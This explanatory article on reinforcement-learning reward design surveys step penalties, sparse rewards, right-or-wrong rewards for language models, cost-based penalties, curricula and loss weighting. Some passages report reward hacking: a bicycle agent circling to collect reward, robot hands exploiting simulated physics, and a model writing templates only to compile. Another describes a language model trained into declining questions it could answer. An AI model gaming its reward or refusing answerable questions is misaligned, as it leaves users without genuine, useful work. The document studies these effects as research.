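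Earlier research had concluded from such cases that reinforcement learning could need a number of moves that grows exponentially with the number of states. Koenig and Simmons showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that a small change to the task's representation solves the problem. If the robot gets −1 for every move and nothing for the delivery, Q-learning reaches the goal in a number of moves that grows no faster than the cube of the number of states. This holds for any layout in which moves have no random effects, the robot can always still reach the goal, and the number of actions is not unusually large.

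The best policy under both reward functions is to take the shortest route. With the goal reward, this is true only if the discount factor is below 1, because otherwise every route that ends in a delivery is worth 1. The shortest route is best under the step penalty with or without discounting.

### How a step penalty directs exploration

Without discounting, the robot's first move lowers the estimate for leaving the mail room from 0 to −1. At the first junction, both doors have an estimate of 0. If the robot takes the wrong one, it returns to the mail room, and the estimate for that door becomes −1 + (−1) = −2. The next time it reaches the junction, it compares −2 with 0 and takes the other door. A low estimate also lowers the estimates of actions that lead to it, so the robot gradually turns away from areas it has already searched.

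The table compares the two reward functions. For the step penalty, it assumes that the agent is unlucky and takes the wrong door every time two estimates are equal. Koenig and Simmons trace the route for four junctions in *Exploration with and without a Map*, and the same rules give the figure for eight.

| Junctions | Reward only for delivery: average moves to first delivery | −1 per move: moves to first delivery |
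|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 21 |
| 8 | 766 | 67 |

The penalty makes untried actions look better than tried ones, as the small negative reward may have done in the Hungry Thirsty task. Koenig shows that the goal reward works just as well if the estimates start at 1 instead of 0. An action's estimate then drops to γ once the robot has tried it, so untried actions again look better. The exponential slowdown comes from combining a goal reward with estimates that start at 0, and a designer can avoid it by changing either one.

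The proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for every action in every state. A neural network shares what it learns between similar states and doesn't start with all its estimates at exactly zero, so neither the exponential time nor the guarantee applies to it directly. Search time also depends on the layout. Random search takes exponential time in the junction example because one mistake undoes all the progress so far. In a plain corridor, where a wrong move sets the agent back one step, the number of moves grows only with the square of the corridor's length.

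### Correct reward functions that teach at different speeds

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) measured how much learning speed varies among reward functions with the same optimal policy. They used a small grid where an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. They generated about 10 million reward functions by giving each state a random reward between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the intended policy optimal.

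Sowerby and colleagues then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps with each of these 5,000 functions and counted the steps at which the agent preferred the intended action. The counts differed greatly, although all the functions would have produced the same policy after enough training. They looked at two properties that might explain the differences.

The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a given state. When it is small, a slight error in the agent's estimates can make the wrong action look better.

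The subjective discount measures how far ahead an agent has to look. Lowering the discount factor can change which policy is best. The subjective discount is the lowest value the discount factor can be reduced to, starting from its actual value, before the intended policy stops being optimal. Among the random reward functions, those with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning, though the relationship wasn't perfect.

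#### A corridor of 60 states

Sowerby and colleagues also tested a 60-state corridor in which the agent starts at the left end and must reach the right end. They used a discount factor of 0.95 and compared a goal reward, a step penalty and a combination of the two.

| Reward function | At the goal | Elsewhere | Action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0024 | None |
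| Step penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Combination | 1 | −1 | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

Each action gap is the return the agent loses by wasting one step at the left end, 59 moves from the goal. Under the step penalty, a wasted step adds one more −1 at the end of the trip, so the agent loses 0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485 after discounting. Under the goal reward, a wasted step only delays a reward worth 0.0485 at the start, so the agent loses 5% of that, or 0.0024. Sowerby and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.01 when they calculated the subjective discount, so the goal reward has no subjective discount. As expected from these figures, the agent learned more slowly with the goal reward than with the other two, which performed similarly.

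But the action gap can't be the whole explanation. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would increase the gap to the same 0.0485, but it would also multiply all of the agent's estimates by 20. Their order wouldn't change, so an agent that started with estimates of zero would explore just as randomly. Sowerby and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting rewards to between −1 and 1. The corridor is also one of the easier layouts for random search, which crosses it in about 3,500 moves on average. The experiment therefore confirms that learning is slower with a goal reward, but not that it takes exponential time.

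#### Subgoals that slow the agent down

Sowerby and colleagues rewarded progress along the corridor by placing a subgoal at every third state, 19 in all, and giving the agent −0.7 there instead of −1. The intended policy was still optimal, but the agent learned more slowly than with the combination reward, which had no subgoals.

A likely reason is that stepping back onto the last subgoal was almost as good as moving on, because the agent would immediately receive the smaller penalty again. If the advantage for subgoals had been somewhat larger, the best policy would have been to go back and forth. When the subgoal rewards instead increased towards the goal, the subjective discount fell from 0.951 to 0.823 and the agent learned much faster.

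They got similar results when every state had its own reward. One such reward function performed well, and they calculated that it had a large action gap and a low subjective discount. Another, with an action gap near zero, performed much worse. A dense reward therefore isn't necessarily easier to learn from than a sparse one.

The improvement from a carefully designed reward can also be modest. On the lava grid, the standard rewards are −0.04 per step, 1 at the goal and −1 in the lava. Sowerby and colleagues' method changed them to about −0.02, 0.61 and −1, and the agent preferred the intended action on 88,364 of 100,000 steps, up from 83,666 with the standard rewards. Calculating these values requires the intended policy and a model of the environment, which designers of real systems often don't have. Most of these tests also used Q-learning with fixed settings, so Booth and colleagues'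 warning about overfitting applies to them.

### Rare rewards and late rewards

A reward can be sparse because few behaviours earn it, or because the agent receives it only at the end of a long task. The delay was the main problem for a Dota 2 agent that learned about ten times more slowly when trained only on wins and losses. Mathewson reports this result in a discussion of OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, but OpenAI (2018) says the experiment used an earlier one-on-one agent.

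With the simpler reward, that agent scored 70 on the TrueSkill player rating system, a level OpenAI describes as semi-professional. OpenAI presented this as surprisingly good for such a simple reward. The best agent with the richer reward, which included credit for kills, scored 90. This comparison comes from a single experiment, and OpenAI doesn't say how long each agent trained, so some of the 20-point difference may be because the agent with the simpler reward trained less.

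The agent learned by playing against itself, so every game had a winner, even at the start when both sides played badly. The hard part was working out which of its many moves had helped it win.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate the two effects mathematically. In their model, an agent chooses a series of movements and gets a high reward only if it ends up close to a target. Apart from a small cost for effort, the reward depends on where it stops. If the agent initially misses by a distance d, the time it needs to learn is roughly proportional to

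e^(d²/2) / d²

when d is large. Here d is measured in units of the target's effective size, which includes the random variation in the agent's movements as well as the target's real width. An agent that starts six units away needs roughly 100,000 times as long as one that starts three units away. More random movement makes the target effectively larger, because the agent hits it by accident more often.

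Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent can miss. But it doesn't grow with the number of movements in an episode, as long as longer episodes don't make the agent's initial misses larger. With many movements, the agent first learns to reach the target and only later learns to take an efficient route. Vastola and Rajan conclude that learning slows severely because rewards are rare, and that delaying them does comparatively little harm.

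That conclusion may be too favourable to late rewards, because the model follows the average update and leaves out the random noise in individual updates. A reward that arrives after many actions makes updates noisier, since it is hard to tell which actions deserve the credit. The Dota agent learned ten times more slowly although it won plenty of games, which suggests that late rewards slow learning too.

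In the model, rare rewards slow learning less when the target's position varies widely between episodes and the agent receives information about it. Learning time then grows polynomially instead of exponentially. Early in training, the agent's responses to this information temporarily strengthen, which has the same effect as more exploration.

### When sparse rewards produce better policies

Slow learning doesn't necessarily lead to a worse result. On the Hungry Thirsty task, the plain task metric was the best reward function for two of the four algorithms that Booth and colleagues tested. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar advantage in a task where a simulated two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target and stay there. They compared three reward functions:

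- The guiding reward subtracts the distance to the target at each step and gives 1 inside the target.
- The contact reward gives 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere.
- The minimum-time reward gives −1 at every step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops, which ends the episode.

Some researchers call the minimum-time reward sparse because it gives every step the same value, so the agent can tell good attempts from bad ones only by their length. Koenig and Simmons recommend this same step penalty.

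Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward. Those with the guiding reward learned quickly, while those with the minimum-time reward learned slowly and less consistently. But by the end of training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times faster in the easy version and about twice as fast in the hard version, which had a smaller target. They also stayed on the target longer. In the hard version, they scored better on the guiding reward than the agents that had trained on it.

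The groups differed in more than their reward functions. Minimum-time agents had to bring the fingertip almost to rest to finish an episode, while the others trained in fixed-length episodes with no such requirement. That requirement may have taught the minimum-time agents to stop on the target instead of passing through it, so the results don't show that sparseness itself improved the policies.

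Vasan and colleagues also tried to predict when sparse rewards would work. They counted how often an untrained agent reached the goal by accident in 20,000 steps, and found that agents with higher counts learned better. The count depended on the time limit after which the software moved the arm to a new starting position. If the limit was too short, the arm rarely had time to reach the target, and if it was too long, the arm could get stuck in unhelpful positions.

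They judged that reaching the goal by accident ten times in 20,000 steps was enough. With their settings, about one in every eight updates would then include an example of success. By choosing time limits that met this target, they trained four different physical robots from camera images in two to three hours each, using only a reward of −1 per step.

### Right-or-wrong rewards for language models

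Language models are the most prominent recent success for sparse rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a maths or programming problem and a program checks the answer. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however close the reasoning came. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, gives as a prominent example DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, late 2026) describes the method as a dominant way to train reasoning models.

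The method works because these language models have already learned from a huge amount of text, including worked solutions, before reinforcement learning begins. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average for one success. A program that wrote a ten-word answer by picking each word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 10^47 attempts on average to produce one particular answer. Pretraining may raise p to 0.25, so that the model needs only four attempts on average.

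GRPO, a widely used algorithm, shows how p affects learning. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer scores 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25 before any division. The model then becomes more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, each reward equals the average, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

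The chance that a group of eight contains both correct and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate p | Average attempts per success | Groups of eight that teach the model something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.7% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

The success rate matters in the same way as the accidental hits in the robot experiments. Pretraining makes right-or-wrong rewards practical for problems near the top of the table, but learning is still slow for those near the bottom.

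#### Problems that a model almost never solves

Models rarely or never solve many of their training problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard maths collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that another model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems.

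Such counts depend on how many attempts the model gets. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) counts a problem as unsolvable if the model fails it 64 times in a row, which happened for about 7% of 2,000 competition problems. But a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of being counted as unsolvable. The model can solve such a problem, although fewer than one in twelve groups of eight attempts would include a success for it to learn from.

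The limit on answer length also affects how many problems seem hard for a model. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising this limit from about 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. The model and the reward stayed the same, so many of the problems had looked hard only because the model ran out of space.

When a problem is hard for other reasons, progress tends to be sudden. Zhu and colleagues describe problems that stay unsolved for many training steps and then quickly become solvable. This is expected, since a first success raises p, which makes the next success more likely.

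Qu and colleagues tested several ways to bring about that first success. Rewarding the model for more varied output made its answers increasingly random without making more of the hard problems solvable. Adding easier problems to the training set left the model solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone. The updates mostly improved its performance on problems it could already solve.

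Giving the model the opening of a human-written solution and letting it continue from there worked better. This raised p enough for the model to earn some rewards, and what it learned carried over to the same problems without the openings. It solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) raises p by rewriting hard problems in simpler forms. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. Both approaches keep the right-or-wrong reward but change the starting point or the problem.

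Other researchers have tried to help models learn from failed answers. Zhu and colleagues found that when a model was close to solving a problem, it was more uncertain near the start of its failed answers than it was on problems that stayed unsolved. They penalised these failures more heavily because they thought the model could still easily switch to another approach. With 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved rose by 10.0 percentage points on one competition test and 6.6 on another.

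A designer can also make the reward denser again by giving partial credit. *SpeechGym* (2026) describes training voice assistants to carry out customers' requests with software tools. When only the final outcome counted, the model could learn from 16% of the groups of conversations. Giving credit for each correct use of a tool raised this to 99.6%, because two failed conversations could now get different scores.

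More feedback does not always improve learning, however. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a language model judged how much progress each answer had made, without seeing the answer key. Training on these judgements worked as well as training on the answer key for the full set of maths problems, but less well for the hard ones, where partial credit should have helped most. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model wrote programs and proofs that they were correct. Partial credit for programs that merely compiled made training possible, but it also encouraged the model to write templates designed to compile.

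## Why can realistic costs and penalties slow learning?

Sparse rewards slow learning by giving the agent too little feedback, but an agent can also learn badly from a reward that arrives at every step and reflects real costs. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive a simulated 40-tonne truck 2.2 kilometres along a highway, with rewards based on real prices. Each second cost the driver's wage, at €50 an hour, plus electricity at €0.50 per kilowatt-hour. A collision, a near collision or leaving the road cost €1,000, the owner's typical share of an insurance claim. Arriving earned €2.78, the cost of an ideal trip plus 20% profit.

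The truck learned to drive very slowly. Pathare and colleagues then tried increasing the payment for arriving and, in a separate experiment, dividing the running costs by the distance covered each second.

| Reward function | Trips completed | Average speed | Wages and electricity per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prices | 3.6% | 2.4 m/s | €6.88 |
| Payment for arriving × 10 | 1% | 1.6 m/s | €6.91 |
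| Payment for arriving × 36 | 98.8% | 18.2 m/s | €3.58 |
| Running costs divided by distance | 73.3% | 14.4 m/s | €4.50 |

The truck trained with the payment inflated to about €100 drove faster and cost less real money to run than the one trained on real prices. It also crashed or left the road on 0.8% of trips, compared with 3% for the slower truck. At real prices, ignoring discounting and near collisions, the fast truck lost about €9 per trip and the slow one about €37. The slow truck therefore did worse on the reward function it was trained on, which suggests that learning failed.

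Realistic costs may slow learning because slowing down always improves the next reward. The wage is 1.4 cents per second at any speed, while electricity costs about 0.9 cents per second at 22 m/s and less than 0.1 cents at a crawl. Driving fast saves money only because the wage stops on arrival, and a crawling truck runs out of time before it arrives. If the costs are divided by distance, driving faster lowers the cost immediately, but the total is no longer an amount of money.

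The truck's reward function had conflicting terms, and one of them, the €1,000 penalty, was about 2,000 times the profit from an ideal trip. These two problems can occur separately and have different remedies. A third problem affects programs that don't explore at all. Weighting errors by their real cost can reduce what a program gains by learning to tell cases apart.

### Learning the task before the penalties

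Robot designers often add penalties for jerky, wasteful or fast movement. An agent discovers its task partly by moving at random, which incurs these penalties, and it can avoid most of them by keeping still. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden therefore split training into two stages. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, first trained agents on a base reward for the task and then switched to the full reward function. In a later version, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, the reward is

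(1 − w) × base reward + w × auxiliary reward

where the auxiliary reward contains the terms for how the robot should move. Training starts with w = 0. When the base reward stops improving, the program raises w to its target over 200,000 steps.

They added this method to SAC and TD3, two common algorithms that train one network to choose actions and others to estimate the actions' values. Both learn from stored experience. The program records the base and auxiliary rewards separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old experience whenever w changes.

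The table compares agents trained in two stages with agents trained on the full reward from the start, averaged over both algorithms.

| Tasks | Auxiliary terms | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 control tasks, such as walking and swimming | Small actions | Base reward, from 0 to 1 | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| 4 robot-arm tasks, w = 0.25 | Smooth commands, low jerk, low effort | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
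| Wheeled robot among obstacles | Set speed, planned path, low acceleration | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The method helped most when the penalties had kept the ordinary agent from learning the task at all. In one control task, where a simulated finger has to spin an object, the ordinary SAC agent never learned to spin it and scored 0.44 on the full reward, while the two-stage agent scored 0.83.

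The method had little effect on tasks that agents could not learn even without penalties, or on tasks such as balancing a pole, where good performance already requires small actions. Some agents lost part of their skill in the second stage. On a few tasks, the two-stage agents scored lower on the full reward, mostly where the ordinary agents had collected the auxiliary reward without learning the task. In those cases, the full reward function seems to favour the wrong behaviour.

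The same may be true of the robot-arm tasks at w = 0.75, where both kinds of agent ended up with success rates near zero. The two-stage agents had practised the task without penalties, so a lack of early exploration can't easily explain their failure. A curriculum can help an agent find a good policy, but it doesn't change which policy is best under the final reward function.

The timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough for the agent to learn the task. In the 2024 experiments, resetting the networks at the switch made performance much worse, so most of the benefit came from what the agent had already learned. In a workshop version of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the stored experience did little harm in simple tasks but hurt the wheeled robot's performance.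 All these results come from simulation, with only two to four runs per setting.

Other researchers independently reached similar conclusions. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021), a robot had to move objects without disturbing others. Some of the agents trained on the full objective from the start almost never succeeded, so the researchers first trained agents on the original task. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) describes a smoother version that multiplies the extra reward by the agent's current score on the main task, so the extra reward has little influence until the agent becomes competent.

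Pathare and colleagues also tried a curriculum, but it made almost no difference. With the costs divided by distance, the truck completed 73.5% of trips with the curriculum and 73.3% without it. However, the Chalmers method would have started with the payment for arriving, whereas this curriculum started with crash penalties and wages, then added the cost of electricity, and added the payment for arriving last. With undivided costs, the truck completed 45% of trips after the first stage and 10% after the second, when the cost of electricity made slow driving attractive.

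### Rare, very large penalties

A single penalty can also cause trouble if it is large and rare. A self-driving car that gets a reward of 1 per kilometre needs a crash penalty of about 511,000 to match the safety of drivers in their fifties. If the car is already twice as safe, crashing once every 1,022,000 kilometres, its average reward for driving is 0.5 per kilometre, so it should drive.

The car can't easily learn this from experience. Nearly every kilometre brings a reward of 1, and a very few bring about −511,000. The rewards' standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is about 505. An average over n kilometres is typically wrong by 505/√n, so the error falls to 0.5 only after about a million kilometres. Before its first crash, the car overestimates the value of driving. If it crashes once in the first 10,000 kilometres, its average reward over that distance is about −50 per kilometre,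 and it greatly underestimates the value of driving.

Neural networks make the problem worse. Training usually minimizes squared error, so an error of 1,000 pushes the network's estimate 1,000 times as hard as an error of 1. The network uses the same weights for many situations, so one crash can also disturb its estimates for situations unrelated to crashing.

*Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) reports this effect in robots that had to reach a position and hold it. The reward function penalised the square of their velocity, so a few fast movements produced very large penalties. Capping only this penalty made the value estimates much more accurate and prevented a collapse in performance, though the detailed measurements come from single runs.

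Some values are hard for a network to represent even without noise or exploration. Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *In reinforcement learning, all objective functions are not equal*, calculated the optimal values for a task and trained a network to reproduce them. The difficulty varied by several orders of magnitude depending on the objective function.

#### Agents that learn to stay put

Penalties can also discourage an agent from trying to reach its goal. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small island to a goal. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode, and only reaching the goal earned a positive reward. The agent learned to assign low values to every move, whether risky or safe, and stepped back and forth near the start until time ran out.

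When Mani and colleagues added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's observations, the same algorithm learned the best route under the same penalty. The agent had struggled mainly because it could not tell where the penalty applied. Designers usually can't supply such distances, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to predict how soon the agent would reach danger. Adding these predictions to the observations improved safety and performance in several simulated tasks.

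In *Trajectory First* (2025), a robot that had to press a button avoided touching it at all when collision penalties were greatly increased. Agents that started from trajectories that already reached the button solved the task under the same penalties. Freitag and colleagues left collision penalties out of a wheeled robot's reward function because they mainly hindered exploration and didn't improve the final policy. Collisions still ended the episode, so a robot that lost reward at every step could lose less by crashing immediately. To avoid this, they let the other reward terms be positive as well as negative.

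*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead keeps a penalty of 500 for a crash and adds a small reward for any movement so that the robot doesn't freeze. The movement reward needs to stay small because the robot can also collect it by turning in circles.

Large penalties don't always leave an agent stuck with cautious behavior. *BXRL* (2026) describes a simulated car whose largest reward term was the penalty for collisions. The car first learned to survive by slowing down and staying in the right-hand lane. After about 4 million steps, it learned to speed up, even though this led to a few more collisions.

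A penalty can even speed up learning. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), robot hands trained in simulation could exploit the soft physics by forcing their fingertips into the piano. With a collision penalty to discourage this, the robot improved faster at first, but training without the penalty reached the same final performance after about 2 million episodes. The robot didn't need these collisions to discover how to play, whereas the button-pressing robot had to risk contact to find its reward.

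#### Clipping and normalisation

Researchers faced the problem of scale when they began training agents on Atari games, some of which award points in ones and others in thousands. The DQN algorithm clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. This let researchers use the same settings for all games, but it also changed the objective.

Suppose a game offers targets worth 10 points that take one second to hit, and targets worth 1,000 points that take five. In a minute, an agent can hit 60 small targets for 600 points or 12 large ones for 12,000. If rewards are clipped to a maximum of 1, the small targets earn 60 and the large ones only 12, so the agent learns to prefer the small ones. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that when every reward is larger than 1, a clipped agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much. Clipping works well in games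 where scoring more often also leads to a higher total.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, an alternative to reward clipping. It leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the values the network has to predict, so that they keep an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of the network's updates varied between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced this factor to nearly 10,000, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than 100.

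*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied Pop-Art to a single agent that learned 57 games at once. With clipped rewards, the agent's median score was 110% of a human's, compared with about 60% for an agent without Pop-Art. With unclipped rewards, the median was 101% with Pop-Art and close to zero without it.

Pop-Art can fail when large rewards appear before it has adjusted its scale. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) suggests this is why Pop-Art performed poorly in a system whose training data included highly rewarded states from the start. The system instead used a function that compresses large values while preserving their order. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this became the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards.

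Many current algorithms include such safeguards. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on several versions of a reward function at once and reported no additional instability, although most versions had similar scales. Normalisation makes large values easier to learn, but it doesn't make rare crashes more frequent, so the car in the example would still need about a million kilometres of experience.

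The problem of scale also arises with language models. To discourage false answers, developers can give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above p, the penalty must be p/(1 − p), which is 1 for p = 0.5 and 99 for p = 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that questions with a high p can therefore dominate training and make it unstable. Multiplying all the rewards for a question by 1 − p solves this. At p = 0.99, a correct answer earns 0.01 and a wrong one −0.99. The best decision is the same because the ratio is still 99 to 1, but no reward or penalty is larger than 1.

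Normalisation can also change the objective by accident. GRPO, an algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same question, often divides each score by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose a model declines seven times out of eight and answers wrongly once, for a penalty of 4.5. After normalisation, the wrong answer scores −2.65, and it would score the same with a penalty of 1 or 100, because the spread grows with the penalty. A single correct answer among seven refusals would score +2.65. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model rarely answers, this teaches it to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, although a penalty of 4.5 should have made it wait until it was 82% sure.

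### Incentives to choose and incentives to learn

The truck and the island agent had to explore to find good behaviour. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that realistic costs can hurt learning even without exploration. They studied supervised classification, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answer rather than by taking actions and receiving rewards. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the program's predictions are from the labels.

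Autor and colleagues' main example is detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case can be deadly, while a false alarm is an inconvenience, so a hospital might count a missed case as 99 times worse. Developers commonly multiply the loss on pneumonia images by 99 during training. They compared this practice with training on the ordinary loss and applying the weight to the finished predictions.

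#### How the weight changes what learning is worth

Let q be the true probability of pneumonia given what the program can see in an image, and let p be its prediction. The expected weighted loss is

−99q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The prediction that minimises it is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A true probability of 0.1 therefore becomes a prediction of 9.9/10.8 ≈ 0.917, and a probability of 0.5 becomes 49.5/50 = 0.99. These predictions lead to the right choice, because the hospital should treat an image as pneumonia whenever the true probability q is above 0.01, and the prediction p is then above 0.5.

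The weight also changes how much the program gains by learning. Suppose it can't yet distinguish two equally common groups of images, so it gives both the same prediction. The table shows how much its average loss would fall if it learned to tell them apart. The weights are 1.98 and 0.02, which keep the ratio of 99 to 1 and average 1, so that the scales are comparable.

| True probabilities in the two groups | Fall in ordinary loss | Fall in weighted loss |
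|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 and 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Weighting cuts the gain from distinguishing 0.1 from 0.5 by a factor of about 13. It slightly increases the gain in the second row, where the hospital should treat one group and not the other. The weighted loss therefore rewards the distinctions that matter for the final decision. But a network must learn to recognise signs of pneumonia before it can make such fine distinctions, and weighting reduces the gain from learning the coarse ones. Autor and colleagues likewise note that weighting increases the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and that it could work well where the early stages of learning are very easy.

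Multiplying both weights by 13 would restore the gain in the first row. Autor and colleagues reply that engineers would then have to make each update smaller to keep training stable, which would cancel the effect.

#### Results on X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues trained each model five times and measured the weighted loss (lower is better) on new images. They repeated the test with other lung conditions and with CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, where they gave the extra weight to cats or maple trees.

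| Condition or object with 99 times the weight | Weight applied in training | Weight applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

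Applying the weight after training gave a lower average weighted loss in every case, even though the other models had trained on that loss. For pneumonia, the loss was lower after every pass through the training data and in every run. The final classifications improved less, because a better probability often leads to the same classification. Their score, which also counts the favoured class 99 times, rose by 5.8% for pneumonia but didn't change on average for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

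The experiments show that weighting hurt these models, but they don't establish that the incentive to learn was the cause. Cats appear in about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and a weight of 99 gives those photographs 92% of the total weight, so the network learns mostly from them. In the pneumonia task, the heavily weighted images are only 0.3% of the training set, so their updates may also be noisy, like those from rare crash penalties.

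Weighted training is sensible when nobody can adjust the model's predictions later. When Autor and colleagues left the ordinary models' predictions unadjusted, the models trained with weights did much better on the weighted loss. Earlier researchers had also reported gains from weighted training on standard datasets. If a model could learn the true probabilities perfectly, weighted training would give the same result as ordinary training with later adjustment.

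### From classifiers to agents

Autor and colleagues don't apply their argument to sequential tasks, and their formula depends on a loss for predicted probabilities, which most agents don't have. But a reward function also does both jobs, determining which policy is best and driving the learning. The danger may be greater in reinforcement learning, because a classifier trains on every X-ray whatever it predicts, while an agent that stops moving also stops collecting evidence.

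Che and colleagues show this with a small language model, which they trained to answer short factual questions or decline, using the penalty rule described earlier. Many of the questions were too hard for it, so answering everything would have lost points on average. A perfectly rational agent would decline only the hard questions, but the model also learned to decline questions it could answer. On a separate set of such questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer them, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

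The hard questions had taught the model to decline in general. When the researchers removed the rewards for those questions, its probability of answering the others stayed at 1.000. Recovery is difficult because the size of each update is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5, but about 0.008 when a is 0.008. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. A larger model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

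Che and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles applying the weight after training. The model answers every question, and its confidence is recorded. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence. The penalty for errors determines only how confident the model must be to answer once it is in use. With this method, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

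The researchers chose the mixture of questions to meet the conditions for a collapse, and they tested only one family of models. Other teams have reduced false answers with a penalty of 1 without making their models refuse everything. Such a penalty is less likely to make answering everything a losing strategy.

The remedy is harder to apply to the truck. Answering a question takes one step, and the developer can work out from the model's confidence what a penalty would imply. A truck's policy only chooses manoeuvres and doesn't output a probability of a crash that a designer could multiply by €1,000 after training. An agent that learns a separate return for each objective makes the remedy more practical, because its designer can change the weights later. But its estimates are reliable only for the kinds of driving it tried in training, and a truck that trained without a crash penalty may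 never have tried driving carefully.

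## When can a training reward safely differ from the real objective?

Pathare and colleagues' truck performed best at real prices when they trained it with a hugely inflated payment for arriving, but they could not have known in advance that it would. Two theories address when a designer can deliberately depart from the real objective. In potential-based shaping, the designer can add only rewards whose form ensures they can't change which policy is best. In the optimal reward problem, the designer can use any reward and judges it by how well the trained agent does on the real objective.

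### A bonus for going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

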